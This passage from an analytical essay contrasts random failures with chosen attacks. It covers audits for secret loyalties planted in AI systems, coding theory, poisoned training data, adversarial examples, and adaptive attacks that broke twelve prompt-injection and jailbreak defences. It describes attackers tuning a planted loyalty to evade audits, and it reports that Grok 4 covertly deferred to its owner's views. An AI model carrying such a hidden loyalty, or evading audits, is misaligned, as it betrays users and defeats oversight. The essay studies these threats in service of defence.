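Equal odds also suit the auditors only if every name matters equally to them. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a defender can cover only one of three targets at a time, and all three appeal equally to the attacker. To minimise the attacker's gain, the defender should cover each target a third of the time. But catching the attacker is worth more to her at some targets than at others, so to make her own worst result as good as possible, she should cover them with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Unequal harm can also justify unequal odds, so auditors who feared a loyalty to a general more than one to a pop star would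 have reason to draw the general's name more often.

### What an obscure principal costs

Choosing an unlisted principal has serious drawbacks for some attackers and none for others. A president who wants a loyal AI system gains little by making it loyal to an unknown cousin, who might keep the benefits or expose the plan. The president could use a shell company, but that creates records and requires other people to run it.

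The system may also have no information about the cousin. Ordinary training data covers a famous politician's aims, allies and rivals, but an attacker would have to add the same kind of information about somebody obscure, which people who inspect the data could notice. An obscure principal also usually has less money and influence to help the system with.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a loyalty to the president himself is worth 100 to him and costs 10 to plant, while a loyalty to his cousin is worth 50 and costs 30. With no audit, he would use his own name and expect a gain of 90. With the list audit, his own name carries an 80 per cent chance of discovery, so its expected gain falls to 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. His cousin's name gives 50 − 30 = 20, so he uses that instead. The audit catches nothing, but it reduces his expected gain from 90 to 20. If planting the loyalty to his cousin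 cost 45, it would gain him only 5, and he would do better to use his own name and accept the risk of discovery.

An engineer who wants the system to serve the engineer is already absent from a list of presidents and chief executives, and so gives up nothing to avoid it. A short list therefore works best against prominent people who cannot easily use a substitute. To cover insiders, auditors would have to include everyone with enough access to plant a loyalty, perhaps hundreds or thousands of people at a large company, and would then need to test only a sample of them.

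### Origin and content

So far the example has compared accidental loyalties with planted ones, but a hidden goal need not be a loyalty. Whether somebody planted the goal or it emerged from training by accident, it may or may not favour a principal.

| Origin | Loyalty to a principal | Some other hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An employee alters training data so that the system serves that employee | An extremist plants an ideology through the training data |
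| Accidental | A badly designed reward leads the system to favour the company's chief executive | The system comes to value its own survival during reinforcement learning |

People often discuss only two of these four cells, planted loyalties and accidental goals of other kinds, and most real cases would probably fall in those two. But a defence may depend on only one of the two distinctions. Testing names from a list works only for goals that have a beneficiary, whether the goals were planted or accidental. Locking down the training data helps against anyone who wants to plant a goal, whether or not the goal has a beneficiary.

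### What changes when somebody plants the goal

An attacker has to act on the training process from outside, for example by altering data, changing the system's parameters or interfering with an audit. Developers can restrict who can do these things and require a second person to approve each change. A successful attack may still leave traces in logs or in the data. These measures do little about a goal that emerges by accident, because nobody has tampered with anything.

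The attacker may be one of the people who control access. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that companies check every request for access to the training process, including those from executives. Inspecting the training data also has limits, since researchers have shown that innocuous-looking data can pass on behavioural traits.

An attacker can also study the auditors' methods and practise against them. Suppose the attacker adjusts a planted loyalty until the tests catch it only 10 per cent of the time when the auditors test the right name. With the random draw, auditors would then catch it in 1 per cent of audits instead of 8. Ordinary training doesn't adapt to the audit unless developers use audit results to decide how to train the system.

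Attackers usually have something to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter them. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, studied this with a version of the security game in which the defender also chooses a fine. One of their examples is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. If the hospital audits a record with probability *q* and sets a fine of *x*, an employee who misuses that record expects

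*q* × (gain if audited − *x*) + (1 − *q*) × (gain if not audited).

The employee pays the fine only if the hospital audits the record the employee targeted. Blocki and colleagues assume, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, that the employee knows the audit probabilities. Their model also counts heavier fines as a loss to the hospital, because they can frighten honest staff and make them less productive.

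With the list audit, no fine will deter an attacker who picks an unlisted name, because *q* is zero. With the random draw, a fine can deter the attacker because there is some chance of discovery. Suppose that a planted loyalty is worth 100 to the attacker and costs 10, and that discovery makes it worthless. An 8 per cent chance of discovery deters the attacker only if the fine exceeds 1,025, since 0.92 × 100 − 10 = 82 and 82 ÷ 0.08 = 1,025. Ten independent audits raise the chance of discovery to about 57 per cent, and a fine of 60 is then enough. This holds only if the audits really are independent. If the attacker has trained the system to pass a particular test, repeating that test ten times does not raise the chance of discovery.

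The threat of punishment cannot deter a training process, which has no career or liberty to lose. It may also do little to deter a foreign agency whose staff the courts cannot reach.

Finally, an attacker succeeds only if the system ends up loyal to the chosen principal, whereas any harmful hidden goal is bad for the defender, so both can lose. An attacker might hand power to a system that had seemed loyal throughout training and then find that it was pursuing something else, just as the CoinRun agent had seemed to be pursuing the coin. If it is hard to give AI systems the goals people intend, that difficulty hinders attackers as well as honest developers, but it also makes accidental goals more likely.

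Relying on this obstacle would be unwise. The position paper reports that researchers can already train models with publicly available parameters to have secret loyalties that some audits miss. These are demonstrations, and Banerjee and Aarne judge that current systems lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations, though they expect this may change soon. Some attackers might also accept very poor odds. One seeking control of a government may decide that a 10 per cent chance of success is worth the cost and the 90 per cent chance that the system turns on everyone, including them.

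### Planted ideologies and accidental loyalties

An attacker could avoid every list of names by planting an ideology instead of a loyalty, because an ideology has no principal. This seems less likely than a planted loyalty. Few people both hold an extreme ideology and have access to the training of an advanced AI system, whereas anybody with access might be tempted by personal gain. It is also difficult to write down everything one values, and a system with a fixed ideology will keep whatever mistakes its creator made, whereas a loyal system can ask its principal for instructions or follow the principal's changing wishes. An audit that tests only for loyalties would still miss a planted ideology.

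Accidental loyalties have at least one possible precedent. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. A model could acquire such a habit because loyalty to one's maker is common among people and fictional characters in its training data, for example, or because favouring the head of the company may happen to earn good ratings. Grok deferred to Musk's opinions without disclosing it, but that is considerably less than working to advance his interests.

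An accidental loyalty is probably less dangerous than a planted one, because its principal has not been plotting to use it. A chief executive who learned that a model was accidentally loyal to him might report the loyalty and have engineers remove it. But he might also be tempted to keep it, and the loyalty would then have a willing beneficiary.

If accidental loyalties are common, they also make planted ones harder to recognise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 systems contain 100 accidental loyalties, 90 to listed names and 10 to unlisted ones, as well as five planted loyalties. If all five planted loyalties are to listed names, the chance that a loyalty to a listed name was planted is only 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent. If all five are to unlisted names, the chance for a loyalty to an unlisted name is 5 in 15, or about 33 per cent. If accidental loyalties were ten times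 rarer, these chances would rise to about 36 and 83 per cent.

An unlisted principal thus helps the attacker escape the audit, but looks more suspicious if the loyalty is discovered some other way. Loyalty to a famous principal is easier to find but easier to explain as an accident. That explanation also weakens deterrence. If investigators can prove intent in only half the cases they discover, the fine needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example doubles from 1,025 to 2,050.

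Investigators can look for evidence beyond the principal's name. A crude preference for a famous executive could easily be an accident of training, but a loyalty that disappears whenever the system is being tested suggests that somebody may have designed it that way. Access logs and records of changes to the training data could then show whether anyone did.

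## Why random failures and chosen failures differ mathematically

In the list audit example, the same test caught 72 per cent of accidental loyalties and none that an informed attacker planted. Those numbers were invented, but the gap comes from the difference between an average and a maximum. Mathematicians have worked out how large that difference can be in several fields, including communication over noisy lines, learning from faulty data and the classification of noisy pictures.

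### One defence, two risks

Let *s* be a situation, such as a route by which harm can reach a system, and let *h*(*s*, *d*) be the expected harm in that situation under defence *d*. If situations arise by accident with probabilities *P*(*s*), then

average-case risk = Σ *P*(*s*) × *h*(*s*, *d*),

where Σ means the sum over all situations. If an attacker can bring about any situation in a set *A*, then

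worst-case risk = the maximum of *h*(*s*, *d*) over every *s* in *A*.

The probabilities do not appear in the second formula.

Suppose that an accident or attack can reach a system by two routes, and that it does harm with probability 0.60 on route 1 and 0.30 on route 2 (all the numbers here are invented). If 90 per cent of accidents take route 1 and 10 per cent take route 2, the risk from an accident is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57. An attacker would take route 1, so the risk from an attack is 0.60. At this point, measuring only accidents would also give a good estimate of the risk from an attack.

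The designers then build a defence that cuts the probability of harm on route 1 to 0.05.

| Defence | Risk from an accident | Risk from an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Route 1 cut to 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Route 1 made perfect | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The defence removes 87 per cent of the accident risk but only half of the attack risk, because the attacker switches to route 2. Making route 1 perfect would more than halve the remaining accident risk but would not reduce the attack risk. The designers would not learn this from the accident records. Out of 1,000 accidents under the new defence, about 45 would do harm on route 1 and 30 on route 2, so route 1 would still look like the bigger problem.

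A measured average can limit the risk in individual situations. No single term in the sum can exceed the total, so the probability of harm in a situation is at most the average-case risk divided by the probability of that situation. For route 2, this gives 0.075 ÷ 0.1 = 0.75, which is a weak but useful limit. For a route that only one accident in 1,000 takes, the same calculation gives 75, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a route that accidents never take, the average gives no limit.

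Inferring a limit on accident risk from worst-case risk is much stronger than the reverse. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so if an attacker could cause every situation that might arise by accident, the accident risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk.

But the worst case is only the most an attacker could achieve. An attacker who had not heard about the new defence might still take route 1 and succeed 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who wanted something other than what the designers feared might prefer a route that did the designers less harm. The formula also leaves out the number of attacks. If the system had 1,000 accidents and two attacks in a year, the accidents would do harm about 75 times and the attacks less than once. The designers might then reasonably keep working on accidents, as long as they did not quote 0.075 as the risk from an attack.

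### Three flips in three hundred

Engineers who send messages over unreliable lines face the same problem. Suppose a sender has a 100-bit message, and the line sometimes flips a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The sender transmits each bit three times, for 300 bits in total, and the receiver accepts the majority value of the three copies. The receiver still reads a bit correctly if the line flips one copy, but not if it flips two.

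Now suppose that exactly three of the 300 digits flip, at random. The message survives if the flips hit copies of three different bits. Wherever the first flip lands, 297 of the other 299 digits are copies of other bits. If the second flip lands on one of those, 294 of the remaining 298 digits are still safe for the third. The chance of survival is therefore

(297 ÷ 299) × (294 ÷ 298) ≈ 0.98,

and the flips corrupt the message about 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who can choose three digits to flip will pick two copies of the same bit and corrupt the message every time, with one flip to spare. There are 4,455,100 ways to flip three digits out of 300, and 89,200 of them do damage. Random flips seldom produce one of these, but an attacker needs only one.

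A code's guarantee against chosen flips depends on how different its permitted transmissions are. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) defines the distance between two transmissions as the number of digits in which they differ. If the smallest distance between any two permitted transmissions is three, a single error leaves the received digits closer to the correct transmission than to any other, so the receiver can correct the error. When the sender triples every bit, two messages that differ in one bit become transmissions that differ in three digits. The guarantee for the tripled message therefore covers only one flip among the 300 digits, even though 98 per cent of three-flip patterns are harmless.

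Hamming was thinking mainly about accidents. Two computers at the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, which Bell Telephone Laboratories had built from 8,900 relays, had two or three relay failures a day, and calculations often stopped when the machines ran unattended at night. He also mentioned jamming as a situation where his codes might be useful. One of the codes puts four message bits and three check digits into each block of seven and corrects any single error in the block, so the 100-bit message needs only 175 digits.

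Three random flips would corrupt the message about 10 per cent of the time with this code, compared with 2 per cent for the tripled message, because this code has fewer, larger groups. An attacker needs two flips to defeat either code, so the fivefold difference seen in a test on random errors would disappear against an attacker with three flips.

The 2 per cent also depends on how accidents happen. A burst that flips three neighbouring digits will always corrupt the message if the sender transmits the three copies of each bit side by side, but never if the sender transmits the whole message three times over. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, note that some codes that perform almost ideally against independent errors fail badly when errors come in bursts. They consider worst-case codes attractive for lines whose behaviour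 is unknown or changes over time, because these codes assume only a limit on the number of errors.

A guarantee against chosen errors covers every error pattern within its limit, including bursts. *Unique Decoding of Reed-Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) treats random errors as a special case of chosen ones, because an attacker could choose to corrupt digits at random.

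### The limits for long messages

Better codes exist than sending everything three times, but no code can remove the gap entirely. A code's rate is the share of transmitted digits that carry the message, which is one-third for the tripled message. If each digit flips independently with probability *p*, Claude Shannon proved that long codes can make failure as unlikely as anyone wishes at any rate below

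1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This limit, the capacity, is above zero whenever *p* is below one-half. When *p* is exactly one-half, the received digits are random and independent of the message.

The threshold for chosen flips is one-quarter. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, explain that if an attacker may flip a quarter of the digits, no code with a positive rate can guarantee that the receiver recovers the message. This is because any large enough collection of binary strings contains two that differ in about half their digits or fewer. Suppose two permitted transmissions of 1,000 digits differ in 500 places, and the sender transmits the first. If an attacker flips 250 of those 500 digits, the received string differs from each transmission in 250 places, and the receiver cannot tell which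 one the sender transmitted.

If 250 digits flip at random instead, only about half of the flips fall where the two transmissions differ, and the rest move the string away from both. The received string ends up 250 digits from the correct transmission and about 500 from the other, so the receiver can easily choose between them.

If an attacker can flip a quarter of the digits, a positive rate is impossible, because the share of digits that carry the message must shrink towards zero as messages grow longer. A sender can still protect a single bit from 499 flips by repeating it 1,000 times.

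Below one-quarter, the sender can communicate at a positive rate in either case, though more slowly against an attacker. At 10 per cent random flips, the capacity is about 0.53. Nobody knows the exact limit for 10 per cent chosen flips, but formulas that Alrabiah and Guruswami cite put it between about 0.28 and 0.47. Their own paper slightly lowers the upper figure, which nobody had improved in nearly five decades.

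This gap exists partly because the receiver has to give a single answer. Alrabiah and Guruswami note that codes exist with any rate below Shannon's capacity that withstand chosen flips, if the receiver may return a short list of candidates that includes the correct message. In the example with 1,000 digits, the receiver would return both transmissions. This helps if the receiver has some other way to choose between them, but a bank without one could not tell whether "pay" or "do not pay" was the correct message.

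The gap also depends on what the attacker can see. To corrupt the tripled message reliably, the attacker must know which digits are copies of the same bit. Guruswami and Smith describe an older remedy in which the sender and receiver share a secret, which the sender uses to shuffle the digits and flip a random selection of them before transmission. The receiver then undoes both steps. The attacker's three flips land on the original digits as if at random, and succeed 2 per cent of the time. Shuffling alone would not be enough, because if the message contained a single 1, the attacker would still see its three copies among 297 zeros. The secret serves the same purpose as the random draw of names in the loyalty audit.

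Guruswami and Smith constructed codes that do not need a shared secret. The sender tosses coins privately while encoding the message, and the rate can approach Shannon's capacity if the attacker has to choose the flips without seeing the transmission. But the lower threshold returns if the attacker can look at each digit before deciding whether to flip it, even without remembering the earlier ones. Guruswami and Smith prove that no single code with a positive rate works against all such attackers once they may flip more than a quarter of the digits.

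### Faulty training examples

The contrast is starker when the errors are in an algorithm's training examples. Researchers still divide models of such errors into "benign" and "adversarial", as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) does. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) compared one model of each type. In both, an algorithm receives examples of two classes, say edible and poisonous mushrooms, and must learn a rule that misclassifies less than a share ε of each class, however common or rare each species is.

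In the benign model, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, a teacher mislabels each example with a fixed probability. In the malicious model, an adversary has the same probability of getting to replace each example, and can substitute any example it chooses. The adversary knows the true rule, how often each kind of example occurs, and the algorithm's internal state.

With enough examples, an algorithm that chooses from a finite set of rules can tolerate any rate of random mislabelling below one-half. Suppose a random 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, and a candidate rule disagrees with the true rule on 1,000 examples in the sample. The labels will match the true rule on about 600 of these and the candidate on about 400, so the algorithm can look for the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. As the error rate approaches one-half, this gap shrinks and the algorithm needs more examples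 to tell the two rules apart.

For malicious errors, Kearns and Li proved that the error rate must be below

ε ÷ (1 + ε).

If the rule may misclassify at most 10 per cent of each class, the adversary must control fewer than one example in 11, or about 9 per cent. No amount of data or computing power changes this limit.

Their proof sets up two possible worlds that produce the same data. In terms of mushrooms, suppose that brown ones are edible and green ones are poisonous. The algorithm must find out whether red or white is the other edible kind. Whichever it is makes up a tenth of the edible mushrooms, and the remaining colour makes up a tenth of the poisonous ones. One example in 11 is faulty. Among 1,100 mushrooms with the label "edible", the algorithm would on average find these colours:

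| Errors and true rule | Brown | Red | White | Green |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random errors, red is edible | 900 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Random errors, white is edible | 900 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Malicious errors, red is edible | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Malicious errors, white is edible | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With random errors, the edible colour outnumbers the other by ten to one among the examples labelled "edible". The malicious adversary always substitutes the misleading colour, so red and white are equally common whichever is edible. The adversary does the same with the examples labelled "poisonous". A million more mushrooms would show the same proportions, so the algorithm can only guess. If it guesses wrongly, it will reject a tenth of the edible mushrooms and accept a tenth of the poisonous ones.

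For the finite sets of rules that Kearns and Li studied, learning is still possible whenever the malicious error rate is below ε ÷ 4, or 2.5 per cent in this example. The learner can choose a rule that contradicts close to the fewest examples, although finding one may be very slow. The upper limit assumes the least favourable mixture of mushrooms and an adversary who exploits it perfectly. A real saboteur with less information might do far less damage at the same error rate.

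Kearns and Li justified their model without assuming a saboteur. They argued that hardware faults may be rare but can corrupt data in highly unpredictable ways, and that it is hard to defend an assumption that such errors will be well behaved. They also found that random label errors do as much harm as malicious ones when the algorithm sees only examples labelled "edible". The same limit of ε ÷ (1 + ε) then applies to both. Suppose that all the poisonous mushrooms are white and a tenth of the edible ones are red, or the other way round. Every mislabelled mushroom then has the colour that an adversary would have chosen.

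### Noise in pictures

In the examples so far, a low rate of random failure has revealed little about chosen failures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a theorem in geometry to derive a firmer connection between the two for image classifiers. The paper studies Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value. These amounts follow a bell curve with a typical size, or standard deviation, of σ.

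A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values. If distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the noise typically moves the picture by σ × √150,528, or about 388σ.

Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture. The theorem, called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that for any μ below one-half, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest mislabelled picture is at most

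−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that point is −2.33, so the median distance is at most 2.33σ. Noise has carried these pictures about 388σ from the original, but at least half of them are within another 2.33σ of an error. An attacker who starts from one of those needs a change less than a hundredth as long as the random one.

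The random change is so much longer because it combines movements of only about σ in each of 150,528 directions. If a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors, only movement straight towards the boundary brings a picture closer to an error, and an attacker can put the whole change into that direction. A flat boundary is also the best case for the designers because, by the theorem, no other shape with the same error rate in noise can put the errors further from the median noisy picture.

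Reducing random errors increases this distance very slowly. If the classifier mislabelled one noisy picture in a million instead of one in a hundred, the bound would rise only from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very heavy noise, where σ is 0.6 on their scale, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 units away, and they judged changes smaller than that almost imperceptible. Classifiers in 2019 fell far short of that standard. A network they trained on small pictures with much lighter noise correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of its training pictures, but only 77.5 per cent of new pictures with the same amount of noise.

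The theorem applies to noisy pictures and gives no limit for the clean original. If the boundary were exactly flat, the distance from the original to the nearest error would also be 2.33σ at an error rate of 1 per cent. Neural network boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that most pictures they tested came close to this prediction. In one case, a classifier mistook 0.1 per cent of the noisy versions of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. Those versions were typically about 31 units from the original. A flat boundary would have put the nearest "poodle" 0.246 units away, and a deliberate search found one at 0.189. Another search, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

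These searches show that nearby errors exist, but not that anyone will use them. The boxing pirate, for one, could simply crop the picture.

Because of this connection, testers can use random noise to reject some claims of security. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against small alterations and found that none of them reduced errors in noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made errors harder to find, and a simple noise test could have cast doubt on them earlier. Passing the test would not have proved that a defence worked, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on the distance to an error.

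Resistance to small chosen changes also does not guarantee good performance in noise. A handwritten-digit classifier trained to withstand small changes to each pixel read 78.2 per cent of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network read 96.9 per cent. The noise changed many pixels by more than the training allowed for, so the noisy images were outside the defence's boundary.

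## From success inside the boundary to safety, premise by premise

The digit classifier that misread noisy pictures had not broken any promise, because its training covered only small changes to each pixel. Someone who had heard only that it was "robust" might still have trusted it with a noisy picture. People who make this leap are relying on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The defence stops everything inside its boundary.
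2. Nothing outside the boundary matters.
3. Therefore, the system is safe.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But designers usually test only premise 1, often badly, and premise 2 combines two claims that need different evidence.

### Two claims in premise 2

The accident claim is that situations outside the boundary rarely arise by themselves, or do little harm when they do. The attack claim is that no attacker can gain by causing a harmful one.

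Suppose premise 1 is true, so all harm comes from outside the boundary, and let *H* be the greatest harm that any outside situation can cause. If one situation in 10,000 falls outside, the average-case risk is at most *H* ÷ 10,000. But an attacker who can reliably bring about the worst of these situations still causes harm *H*. The attack claim is true only if every harmful option outside the boundary is worth less to the attacker than doing nothing.

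Either claim can be true without the other. If the windows in a street hardly ever break by accident, a householder with a good lock can make the accident claim about her windows, but the attack claim is false because a burglar can break them with a brick. For a house on a flood plain, the accident claim may be false and the attack claim true, because floods ruin the house every few years but no burglar can cause one.

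The attack claim can also become false while the system stays the same. Gruss points out that a bug in an ordinary program used to be mainly a reliability problem, because an attacker first had to reach the machine. With the Internet, he says, "there's always an adversary". Connecting a computer to the Internet doesn't make the bug crash the program more often, so crash records don't show that the risk has changed.

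Designers can sometimes defend the attack claim on economic grounds. Statistical malware detectors make mistakes even on test data, and Gilmer and colleagues say that companies often deploy them assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them. The companies use them where attackers have little financial reason to try, for example against known families of malware that unsophisticated attackers use. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on attackers' incentives, which may change, and a better score on test data would not support it.

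### Tests that missed the errors

Tests that are too weak can make Premise 1 look true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood attackers who had full knowledge of the system but could alter a picture only slightly.

Testers usually search for adversarial examples by calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They make the changes that increase the error, then calculate the gradient again. Seven of the nine defences interfered with this calculation. Some processed the picture in a step that had no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran so many stages of computation that the gradient became too large or too small to use. The search then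 missed adversarial examples that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues designed searches that got round the interference, defeating six of the seven defences completely and one partially. When they tested the defences alone, without the extra training that some designers had recommended, the classifier's accuracy was 0 per cent with four of the defences, 5 and 9 per cent with two others, and 55 per cent with the partially defeated one.

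They did this within the limits that each paper had set, so the designers' own claims were wrong.

A few simple checks might have revealed the problem earlier. If an attacker may change a picture without limit, any classifier should fail every time, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. If the attacker's search still fails sometimes, the search is faulty. Random guessing that finds errors a gradient search missed also suggests a problem with the search.

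The remaining two defences did not interfere with the gradient but used adversarial training, in which designers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Under attack, a defence by Madry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy and the other kept 15 per cent. The attacks on the Madry defence succeeded on many pictures but did not contradict its designers' claims.

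One successful attack refutes premise 1, so defending it requires showing that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. The evidence for the others was that certain searches for attacks had failed.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who defend language models have since repeated the mistake. They mostly work on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which somebody puts instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose attack software they had not adapted to the defence.

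In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences, using whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work against each one. The automated methods repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempt. Most of the 12 defences were originally published with reported attack success rates near zero.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
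|---|---|---:|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
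| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, comes with a standard list of prompt injections. These succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a rate of 2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues used the same tasks with different attacks, which succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For the defences that add instructions to the prompt, they found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on a defended model and those that worked on an undefended one.

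A test on a fixed list of old attacks measures average performance on that list, whereas premise 1 is about the worst attack inside the boundary. Designers may also have trained the defence on similar attacks, which makes the average look better. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before. It implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the substitute task. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent rate might count as a failure outside the boundary if the designers had said that the attacker must not know the task, but the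 76 per cent rate refutes premise 1 wherever they drew the boundary.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defences and tasks attempted by both the participants and the automated search, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The fixed attacks never succeeded. A designer who tested these defences only with the automated search would have missed nearly a third of the failures that people found.

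These rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence, whatever resources that took, so they gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and let the automated search see the detectors' confidence scores, which an ordinary criminal might not get. They used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't establish that it is better than the rest. They think detectors can still be worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

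### Classifiers that kept their promise

In the cases so far, premise 1 was false. Other defences have worked as their designers claimed inside the boundary but failed outside it. One example is the training method of Madry and colleagues, which had survived the tests of Athalye and colleagues. Its designers had also applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where it was meant to withstand any change of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. As of mid-2018, nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts.

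Gilmer and colleagues then tried a different rule, which let the attacker, like the boxing pirate, make large changes as long as the content stayed recognisable. They tested this on digits by letting the attacker change only the background, by any amount, and the classifier got every picture wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and half the time they needed no more than six tries to cause an error. They did not think further progress under the old rule would help, because the background changes were far larger than any limit it could sensibly allow.

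A person can easily read the altered digits. The designers had assumed that an attacker would make small changes everywhere, and had left out large changes in places that don't matter to a reader. Their defence, which nobody could break within that assumption, had an accuracy of zero against these large changes.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured the same problem on photographs. They trained 48 classifiers, each against one of eight kinds of attack, then tested them against other kinds. Of the six kinds used as unforeseen attacks, one limited the total change to the picture, one warped the picture, one altered its compressed encoding, and the other three added artificial fog, snow or patterned noise.

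Each classifier has a score for each kind of attack. The score is its total accuracy over six strengths of that attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against the same attack achieved. A score near 100 means that a classifier does about as well as one trained against that attack. The table gives results for ordinary training and for training against small changes to every pixel.

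| Largest pixel change used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carried over, since even the classifier in the last row scored more than twice as well against the unforeseen attacks as one with ordinary training. But a designer who measured only pixel changes would have seen the score inside the boundary rise by 17 points between the rows for 4 and 16, and missed that the score outside it fell by about 5.

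The last column averages the results of six attacks, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, a training method that mixes random alterations of each picture and uses no adversarial examples. It raised one network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's score improved against five of the attacks but stayed at 1.8 against changes to the compressed encoding. AugMix would therefore help if the six kinds of distortion occurred at random, but not against an attacker who could choose to change the encoding.

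### When protection against one change invites another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in one simple setting designers cannot train against every kind of change at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier must sort inputs into classes A and B using 10,001 measurements. One is a strong clue, equal to +1 for most inputs in class A and −1 for most in class B. The other 10,000 are weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 in class A and −0.03 in class B. The sum of the weak clues averages 300 in class A and −300 in class B, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

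An attacker who may shift every measurement by 0.06 can reverse all the weak clues but cannot turn the strong clue from +1 to −1. An attacker whose changes may total 2 can reverse the strong clue but can lower the sum of the weak clues only from 300 to 298. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the first attack but not the second, and the opposite is true of one that relies on the weak clues.

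Combining the clues differently will not help, because an input from class A with its weak clues reversed has the same statistical pattern as an input from class B with its strong clue reversed. Any answer the classifier gives will be wrong for one of them, so averaged over the two kinds of attack, it does no better than if it always gave the same answer. The reasoning is similar to that in Kearns and Li's mushroom example, where two possible worlds produced the same data.

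Real pictures are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh say their setting is not necessarily evidence that such errors are inevitable in practice. But they found similar conflicts in experiments. Separate classifiers could withstand each of three kinds of change to handwritten digits, but a single classifier trained against all three read only about half the digits correctly under attack. This was partly because it had learned to interfere with the gradient, which made it appear to resist two of the three kinds of change when it did not. In most of their experiments, which included tests on small colour photographs, accuracy fell less, usually by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with a classifier trained for one kind of attack.

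### A correct proof about Wi-Fi

Even a mathematical proof covers only what it models. WPA2, the standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, uses a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point confirm that they share a secret, then agree on a fresh key to encrypt their traffic. Researchers had proved that the handshake kept this key secret and confirmed who was taking part.

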